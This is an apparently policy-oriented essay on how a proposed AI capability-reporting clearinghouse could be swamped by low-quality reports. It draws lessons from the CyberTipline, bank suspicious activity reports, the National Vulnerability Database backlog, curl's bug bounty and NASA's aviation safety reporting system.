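
Sorting also can't help a serious report that is misclassified. Triage that catches 90% of serious reports sends the other 10% to the slow queue. If the office is over capacity, the whole backlog builds up there, so an analyst might never reach those reports.

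### Reports with too little in them

Suppose a developer reports only that its model solved 62% of a set of hacking tasks. An analyst has to write back to ask how hard the tasks were, what tools the model had and how the previous version did. If half of the 1,000 reports need five extra hours of such follow-up, the average report takes 16.9 hours of work instead of 14.4. The average delay then rises from 15 days to 56, almost as much as if the office had received 188 more reports.

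A report that lists every test a developer ran could bury one alarming result among hundreds of routine ones. To preserve secrecy, O'Brien and colleagues recommend collecting only what triage needs, which would also save reading time. A developer could put its most worrying result on the first page, explain why it is worrying, and attach the rest.

### Why heavy fines can make reports useless

Legal penalties for silence can cause all three problems. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains how this can happen with banks' reports of possible money laundering. His model has four steps:

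1. A bank can pay to check a transaction, which gives it a signal that is usually but not always right.
2. The bank decides whether to report the transaction, at a small cost.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves laundering in a transaction that the bank checked or ignored but did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

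A bank that gets a reassuring signal still can't be certain that the transaction is innocent, so it compares the cost of filing a report with the fine multiplied by the small chance of having to pay it.

In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank finds 108 transactions suspicious, nine of them correctly. One of the 892 that look innocent is also laundering. Suppose the government proves 1% of unreported laundering and a report costs $100 to file. If the bank doesn't report an innocent-looking transaction, its chance of being fined is one in 89,200. Once the fine exceeds about $8.9 million, the bank saves money by reporting all 1,000 transactions.

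A report is now no more likely to concern laundering than a transaction the government picks at random. The bank has identified nine of the ten real cases, but the government can't tell which reports they are. Very low fines don't work either. If checking a transaction costs the bank $50, a fine below about $680,000 isn't worth avoiding, and the bank won't check anything.

So as fines rise, successful prosecutions first increase and then fall back to their original level. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue falls if tax rates get too high. With the highest fines, society is worse off than with no reporting at all, because it pays for the checks and paperwork but gets no useful information from them.

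His model also implies that fines should fall when the crime becomes more harmful. The government will investigate a more harmful crime more thoroughly, which already makes silence riskier for the bank. If the government proved 2% of unreported laundering instead of 1%, the $8.9 million limit would halve. After an AI disaster, Congress would be tempted to increase both investigations and fines, which could push companies into reporting everything.

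Takáts found that American data up to 2004 fitted his model, but evidence from Italy is mixed. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues found signs that Italian bankers cry wolf. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections led banks to file more high-quality reports and more poor ones. Pressure from the authorities may improve reports if it makes banks check more carefully.

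### Remedies for crying wolf

Takáts suggests lower fines, or a fine-free period for banks with a good record of reporting. He also suggests charging a fee for each report, because every unnecessary report makes the others less informative and the bank that files it doesn't bear that harm. In the example, a $100 fee would double the fine that a bank could face before it started reporting everything. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so banks would not pay more on average.

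A newer proposal, in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), gives institutions credit for early and accurate warnings under a rule that the authority fixes in advance. The rule uses the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Suppose a developer thinks a finding has a 10% chance of being serious. Its expected penalty is lowest, at 0.09, if it reports 10%, compared with 0.10 if it reports zero and 0.25 if it exaggerates to 50%.

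A report would also be more useful to a clearinghouse if it stated the probability that the finding is serious. But to check those probabilities, somebody has to find out whether each finding was serious, and that may never become clear if nobody misuses the capability. The clearinghouse could instead score developers on something it can observe, such as whether CAISI gets the same result when it repeats the test.

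### Would AI developers behave like banks?

Some of Takáts's assumptions fit AI developers poorly. A bank has to summarize what it knows on a short form, one of hundreds of thousands that the authorities receive, but a developer could attach its full results, and an analyst could call the engineer who ran the test. Takáts also assumes that nobody can later reconstruct why a transaction looked suspicious, whereas officials could rerun a test if the developer had kept the AI model and its records. That would give officials some way to tell honest caution from defensive over-reporting, which is filing worthless reports to avoid punishment.

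O'Brien and colleagues propose penalties for inaccuracy, which would discourage false reports, but a company could still send a hundred accurate, trivial ones without risking a penalty.

Other assumptions fit AI developers well. A developer can rarely be sure that a capability is harmless, and it has to pay for tests before it has anything to report. Those costs create a problem that Takáts identified for banks. If checking is expensive and filing is cheap, a fine large enough to make a bank do the checking is also large enough to make it report everything. With the numbers above, no fine works if checking costs more than about eight times as much as filing. A developer that spends $400,000 on a biological test and $20,000 on the report would be far over that limit. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring a minimum set of tests, so that the fine for not reporting would not also have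 to get developers to test.

For a developer, though, reporting carries the risk of leaks, lawsuits and government restrictions. That discourages trivial reports, much as Takáts's fee would, but it also discourages serious ones. Confidentiality and legal protection would reduce these risks, so a law that combined strong protection with very high fines could produce the flood of reports that Takáts describes.

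That danger is still some way off in the United States, which has no federal duty to report. Even under the rule that BIS proposed in 2024, it was unclear whether the penalties would have "significant bite", according to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future*.

### The case for accepting many false alarms

People who want more reporting can point out that Kraprayoon and colleagues expect a legal duty to report to cover only a few large companies. If those companies sent a total of 300 reports a year, a team of ten analysts could spend 60 hours on each, a much lighter workload than a bank regulator's.

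Storing reports is also cheap. Old routine scores can show whether a sudden jump in one model's ability is part of a trend, and those scores would be missing if developers reported only alarming results.

The most important argument is that a missed catastrophe costs far more than a false alarm. As an invented example, suppose a full check of a flagged report costs $50,000 and catching a serious report early prevents $10 million of expected harm. A check is then worthwhile if the report has more than a 0.5% chance of being serious. At the middle threshold, the chance is about 8%, so rejecting these reports because 92% are false alarms would be an expensive mistake.

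The same numbers show the limit of this argument. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 92 checks, which cost $4.6 million and catch three more serious reports worth about $31 million. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 304 checks, which cost $15.2 million and catch on average 0.9 more serious reports worth $9 million. Average precision at the loose threshold is still 2%, well above the break-even rate of 0.5%, but each extra report has only a 0.3% chance of being serious, so the choice of threshold should depend on the cost and benefit of the extra checks.

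If catching a problem early prevented $100 million of expected harm, the loose threshold would be worth using. That seems a reasonable assumption for findings about biological weapons, where one attack could kill thousands, so a clearinghouse should tolerate many more false alarms about pathogens than about website flaws.

The loose threshold would require about 412 full checks a year, at a cost of $20.6 million, while the proposed budget for the whole office is $8 million. Without more money for staff, those checks would delay the serious reports already in the queue. Lowering the threshold alone could therefore make things worse, so the risk of catastrophe is a reason for a larger office as well as a lower threshold.

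The clearinghouse has more reason to limit the warnings it sends out than the reports it collects. An analyst can file a routine score in minutes, but a false alarm sent to all 17 bodies in the proposed biology group takes up 17 working days if each spends one day on it. It also makes them all a little less likely to act on the next alarm. The office should therefore accept routine results freely and put them straight into a database, but require much better evidence before it asks a hospital or utility to spend money.

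The office should also track how busy its analysts are. Once they regularly work above about 80% of capacity, a few busy weeks can make a serious report wait a month longer. The office would need to hire before a backlog appeared, because new analysts take months to recruit and train.

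## What overloaded reporting systems have shown

For years, some offices that collect other kinds of warnings have received more reports than they could use. O'Brien and colleagues cite one of them, the US tip line for online child abuse, as an example of what over-reporting could do to an AI clearinghouse. Similar problems have affected banks' reports of suspicious customers, the US government's database of software flaws, and the rewards that software projects pay for bug reports. The office that reads pilots' safety reports also receives large numbers of them, but it is able to handle them.

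### The CyberTipline

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, has run the CyberTipline since 1998. Federal law requires US online platforms to report there when they learn that a user has shared child sexual abuse material. NCMEC's staff try to work out where the user is and pass the report to the police, which in the United States often means one of 61 regional task forces. Like the proposed AI clearinghouse, the system has one intake office and many responders.

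The CyberTipline received 1.1 million reports in 2014 and 36.2 million in 2023. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 21.3 million for 2025. Part of the fall since 2023 comes from a change that lets companies bundle reports of the same viral image. The total is a poor measure of how much abuse there is. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that reports had grown steadily over a decade, mostly because more people had social media accounts. The total also depends on how hard each company looks for abuse. In 2023, Facebook filed 17.8 million reports and Apple filed 267.

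The best study of how the system works is *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 66 people, including platform employees, NCMEC staff, police officers and lawyers, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. When one group criticised another, the researchers asked the criticised group to respond. Only about a quarter of the people they approached agreed to talk. Almost all the American officers they interviewed specialised in crimes against children, so the study may understate how much trouble other police have with the reports.

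Officers said they had far too many reports. A single task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 a year. In 2023 the task forces received about 909,000 reports, and Congress gave them $40.8 million, or roughly $45 a report. The AI clearinghouse proposed in 2024 would have $8,000 a report even if the number of reports reached the top of the expected range.

Grossman and colleagues concluded that the main problem was telling the reports apart. Two reports may each say that somebody uploaded one illegal image, but when the police investigate, one leads nowhere and the other leads to a person who is abusing a child. One report of a single image led to five arrests, including a man selling his own son for abuse. An officer said that many of his big cases began as single-file reports with the lowest priority rating.

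No ranking method, including a decision tree like the one CISA uses for software flaws, can by itself separate a serious report from a trivial one when neither contains the fact that distinguishes them. Someone has to get that fact from another source. For example, NCMEC had commissioned a tool to check whether an uploader's internet address also appeared on file-sharing networks known for child sexual abuse material, but had not yet connected it to the tip line. An AI clearinghouse would face the same difficulty if two developers' models got the same score on a hacking test. It would have to rerun the test or ask intelligence analysts what attackers lack.

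### Why companies send so much and explain so little

Platforms already have some of the missing facts. They sometimes give the IP address from which a user logged in, when the police need the one from which the user uploaded the image. Many don't tick the box marking an image as a probable meme, meaning an illegal picture that people share as a joke or in outrage. An officer then spends several minutes closing the report, or gets a search warrant and only afterwards discovers what the picture is.

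One company listed the dates of users' password changes in every report and left officers to guess which accounts had been hacked. Some platforms avoid stating suspicions because a mistaken suspicion could damage a prosecution. Another platform included its investigators' conclusions in high-priority reports and repeatedly warned police to check them, and officers found those reports exceptionally helpful.

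Penalties push companies to file doubtful reports. A platform that sees an explicit picture of someone who looks about 17 and decides not to report it risks a fine if the person turns out to be a child. Since 2024 the maximum fine for a first failure has been $600,000 or $850,000, depending on the platform's size. Reporting an adult by mistake costs the platform almost nothing. "It's best to over-report, that's what we think," one platform employee told the researchers, and then asked whether that was right. NCMEC must pass the reports on, so the police have to decide which ones to ignore. This is close to the "crying wolf" that Takáts predicted for banks.

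Delays also meant that investigators lost data. A former officer described having about 15 solid cases at a time and often reaching a new report only after the platform had deleted the account data, which the law then required it to keep for only 90 days. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) reports that Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the period to a year. The same law also required companies to report child trafficking and online enticement. In 2025 reports of enticement rose 158%, to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose 323%. NCMEC welcomes the increase as a more realistic picture of the crimes, but it also means more reports to read.

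The national total has fallen, but not every police force is receiving fewer reports. Urgente24's *La IA multiplicó el abuso sexual infantil online*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, says tips to North Carolina's task force nearly doubled in a year to more than 52,000. Its commander, Kevin Roughton, said his team spends much of its time on automated reports of teenage gamers insulting each other. The head of Minnesota's unit said her resources had not changed in ten years.

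Estimates of the share of task force reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. In one state, an officer estimated that 3.8% of the reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child who was being blackmailed. Almost everyone the researchers interviewed wanted to keep the system, and they were right, because a tip line that rescues children in a few percent of cases is worth having even if most of its reports produce no result. The complaint is that better reports would have led the police to more of these children.

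### A million reports from Amazon

In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports that companies had marked as involving generative AI, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The New York Times ran a headline saying that AI-generated images of child abuse were flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim.

About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, and none of them concerned an AI-generated image. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon was scanning the data it planned to train its AI models on, and reported anything that matched a database of known images of real victims. The form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for AI-made pictures, for users' requests for such pictures, and, in Amazon's case, for old pictures in training data.

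Amazon had also set its scanner to flag loose matches, and admitted that a high percentage were false. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned this only a week earlier. The reports contained neither the file nor the digital fingerprint needed to check the match. By the end of the year, Amazon's AI business had sent 1.1 million of them. In 2024, Amazon and all its subsidiaries filed 64,195 reports of every kind, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

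The many reports were often wrong, contained little information, and misled people who never saw them. Pfefferkorn took the news as evidence that AI-generated abuse images were rare in the tips, but NCMEC's later breakdown only partly supports her. NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of people possessing, making or trying to make such images, though it puts the number who actually made or possessed them at a little over 7,000.

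An AI clearinghouse could easily cause a similar scare. If it announced that reports of "model autonomy" had risen tenfold, the public would imagine models escaping, when the cause might be that one developer had started reporting every test in which a model used a computer without help.

Amazon's large volume of AI reports also distorts the figures on quality. In 2025 more than 10% of companies' reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place, up from more than 8% in 2024, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. Amazon's AI reports made up about 5% of all company reports in 2025. If nearly all of them lacked a location, the share for other companies fell to around 5%, so their reporting improved.

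### Suspicious activity reports

US banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's FinCEN when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. The duty generally applies to transactions of $5,000 or more, and banks have 30 days to file. Casinos, brokers and money transmitters have similar duties. FinCEN has a staff of roughly 300 for all its work, and it received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

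Nobody at FinCEN could study 4.6 million reports, and nobody has to, because the reports go into a database that investigators search when they already have a name. This makes it hard to say how many are useful. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that the police followed up a median of about 4% of their reports. The group wants less paperwork for its members, and its figure leaves out cases where investigators read a report in the database without contacting the bank. Tax investigators have said that most of the people they recommend for prosecution appear in banks' filings. Both claims can be true. If a small share of the reports helps with most investigations, the police will value the database even though the banks feel that nobody reads their reports.

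Banks have good reason to keep filing reports. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its money laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A year later FinCEN and the bank regulators tried to reduce the pressure to file. They told banks that they don't have to justify in writing each decision not to file, or file a report just because a customer's cash deposits fall close to the $10,000 level at which banks must report cash. This makes it easier not to file without making filing any harder. It should prevent some worthless reports, though a bank's lawyers may keep their old habits as long as an examiner can second-guess them.

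An AI clearinghouse could keep a similar searchable archive. Including routine test scores would let an analyst with an alarming new report look up how earlier models did. But an archive only helps people who already know what to search for. Nobody at a water utility would look up a capability they had never heard of, so someone would still need to read the serious reports as they arrive.

### The National Vulnerability Database

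The National Vulnerability Database was overwhelmed even though nobody filed bad reports. NIST adds a severity score, the type of weakness and a list of affected products to the database's entry for each newly catalogued software flaw. Security tools depend on these details to identify which of a company's programs need attention.

In February 2024 NIST's analysts suddenly slowed down, and within months thousands of software flaws were waiting to be analyzed. NIST hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but it missed that date and admitted its estimate had been too optimistic. By the following spring the analysts were back to their old pace. But the number of new flaws had grown by about a third in 2024, so slightly more arrived than they could process, and the backlog kept growing.

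NIST then began choosing which flaws to analyse. In April 2025 it set aside entries from before 2018. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every new flaw and gave priority to those that attackers were already using and those in software the federal government runs or considers critical. The rest stay in the catalogue without the added details. CISA had meanwhile begun supplying some of the missing information.

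That was a sensible use of scarce analysts, but, like CISA's decision tree, it wouldn't suit an early warning office, which couldn't wait for attacks to begin.

AI is adding to the load. About 48,000 software flaws were catalogued worldwide in 2025, and the raw tally from Anthropic's Project Glasswing alone was nearly as high by November 2026. A capability clearinghouse would avoid most of this load because it would file all the Glasswing findings under one model. But it would share NIST's weakness if its own staff had to fill in the information missing from each report.

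### Bug bounties and curl

Many software projects pay outsiders to report security flaws. One is curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. It started paying in 2019 and had a security team of seven to read the reports.

In July 2025 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI-written nonsense. These reports looked professional, described flaws that didn't exist, and sometimes cited functions that weren't in the program. About 5% of all reports that year identified a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Each report took three or four team members anywhere from half an hour to three hours.

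If three people each spend an hour on every report, the team works about 20 hours for each real flaw when 15% of reports are genuine, and 60 hours when 5% are. The reporter may have spent a minute. Stenberg tried banning people who sent rubbish, but this did little good because new accounts were free. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

People were also using AI to find real problems. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, and the team fixed about 50 of them. By spring 2026 Stenberg was saying that good reports had largely replaced the nonsense, but there were so many that they took up hours of his day. It's hard to know how much ending the payments contributed to this change, because the tools were improving at the same time.

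A clearinghouse that rejected AI-written reports would therefore have been discarding good ones within a year. It would do better to ask every outsider for the details an analyst needs to reproduce the result, such as the exact prompts, the model version and the output. Better reports also create a harder problem, because a team can't clear a backlog by rejecting reports when most of them are true.

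### Why aviation reporting copes

In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach a few weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds, now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

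A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules to NASA within ten days will usually escape a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the breach in another way. Criminal acts and accidents don't qualify. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, remove names before sharing any information. At least two of them read each report soon after it arrives, looking first for hazards that need an immediate alert. They may phone the reporter for details before they destroy the record of who sent the report. They analyse only some of the reports in full, put these in a public database, and publish a monthly newsletter to show people that the reports are read.

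People usually credit the system's success to confidentiality, but I think the limits on the staff's job matter as much. They don't have to investigate each event, prove who was at fault or close a case. If a hundred pilots misread the same chart, the analysts only have to notice the pattern and tell the chart's publisher. The reports are voluntary and mostly unverified, so nobody can use them to calculate how often something happens.

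Pilots also gain something by filing reports, and they know what a near miss looks like. An AI developer would gain less. There are so few frontier companies that removing a company's name from a report would do little to hide its identity, and no clearinghouse could promise that the government wouldn't restrict a dangerous product.

The FAA's false start is still a reason for caution about putting the AI clearinghouse in BIS, which can impose export controls on the companies that report to it. Congress could adopt part of the arrangement that protects pilots who report, by shielding a developer that reports a finding promptly from fines for having reported it late or imperfectly. Officials would still be free to act on the danger itself.

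### How AI reporting compares

| System | Who reports | Penalty for silence | Cost of filing | Checking a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline | Just over 300 companies in 2025, and the public | Heavy fines | Almost nothing once automated | Often a warrant, then months of police work |
| Suspicious activity reports | Thousands of financial firms | Very heavy fines | Staff time on each report | A financial investigation |
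| Vulnerability database | Hundreds of bodies that catalogue flaws | Usually none | Low | Often possible from public details |
| curl's bounty | Anyone | None | Almost nothing with AI | Hours for several experts |
| Aviation reports | Anyone in aviation | None, and filing brings protection | A short form | A telephone call, usually no proof |
| AI capability reports | 5 to 10 main developers, later outsiders | None under federal law | High for the test, low for the report | Days for hacking, much longer for biology |

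AI developers are unlikely to send anywhere near 21 million reports. They face no federal fines for failing to report, and scanners don't find dangerous capabilities thousands of times a day. The clearinghouse's staff could also know all the main developers' test teams by name, whereas police officers can't call every platform about every picture.

Even a small number of companies can overload a reporting system. Five companies sent more than 75% of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025, and one company's change of settings produced over a million. If an AI developer automated its tests and sent the clearinghouse every result above a low threshold, ten analysts could be overwhelmed within a month. The office should agree in advance with each developer on how many reports to expect, and call when the number suddenly changes. Amazon's AI business filed an average of 84 tips a day in 2024 and more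 than 2,000 a day in early 2025, and Pfefferkorn couldn't tell whether anyone at NCMEC had been given a clear explanation for the increase.

The other systems' experience with reports from outsiders is more directly relevant to AI. A public form for AI dangers would attract the same kind of AI-written reports that curl received, probably from people who sincerely believed their chatbot had told them a secret.

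### What the remedies achieved

The CyberTipline already had a standard form when these problems arose. Forms make reports easier to compare, but only if each box means one thing and people fill it in. For AI, a single box for "cyber capability" would risk the same confusion as the "Generative AI" box did. The form should have separate boxes for whether the model completed the task, what tools it had, whether a person helped, and whether anyone has repeated the result. It should also have space for the developer to say how worrying it thinks the finding is and how sure it is of that. Developers and analysts could try the form on a dozen old test results before anyone relied on it.

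Rules on what a report must contain would have stopped most of Amazon's reports, since they lacked the file itself. NCMEC can't easily impose such rules because courts have treated it as part of the government or as its agent. If it told platforms what to look for and report, defendants could argue that the platforms were carrying out government searches without a warrant, and judges might throw out the evidence. Grossman and colleagues found that NCMEC therefore avoids putting its advice to companies in writing.

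This obstacle mostly doesn't apply to capability reports, because a developer testing its own model isn't searching anyone's private messages. It could apply if developers had to hand over users' conversations. Congress could require each report to include the model's version, the test, the result and a contact who ran the test. But a strict rule could delay an urgent warning, so a developer should be able to send two sentences immediately and the rest within a week. The clearinghouse should ask outsiders for missing details before rejecting their reports.

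Feedback has the most encouraging record, at least when it is blunt. NCMEC once emailed a platform whose AI tool was wrongly reporting harmless files. The email was so polite that the company didn't grasp how serious the problem was, and it investigated only after NCMEC said it would name the company publicly. NCMEC listed Amazon's AI business, Grindr and xAI as poor reporters for 2025, and says all three improved significantly in early 2026. Bad press may have contributed to the improvement, and the only evidence for it is NCMEC's own statement.

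Naming companies can also be unfair. Of the 36 companies on NCMEC's list for 2022, 11 had sent six or fewer reports. One company said it had asked three times how to improve and got no answer. NCMEC later limited the list to companies with at least 100 reports. Police had their own feedback form, but officers rarely had time to complete it.

An AI clearinghouse has little excuse for the same lack of feedback. A one-hour call with each of ten developers every three months would take one analyst 40 hours a year. The analyst could tell them which reports led to action, which wasted time, and what was missing. Defenders would have to supply some of this information, so the clearinghouse should ask them one or two questions by telephone and fill in the form for them.

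Making reports more expensive or burdensome to file has the weakest support. Curl stopped paying for reports and the worthless ones later fell away, but better AI tools may explain that. None of these systems has tried the fee that Takáts proposed for banks, and charging for child abuse tips would be hard to defend. For AI, a fee of a few thousand dollars would not deter a large developer but would drive away a graduate student with a real finding. It would be better to require developers to have a named engineer sign each report and answer questions about it, which takes little work for one careful report but a great deal for a thousand automatic ones.
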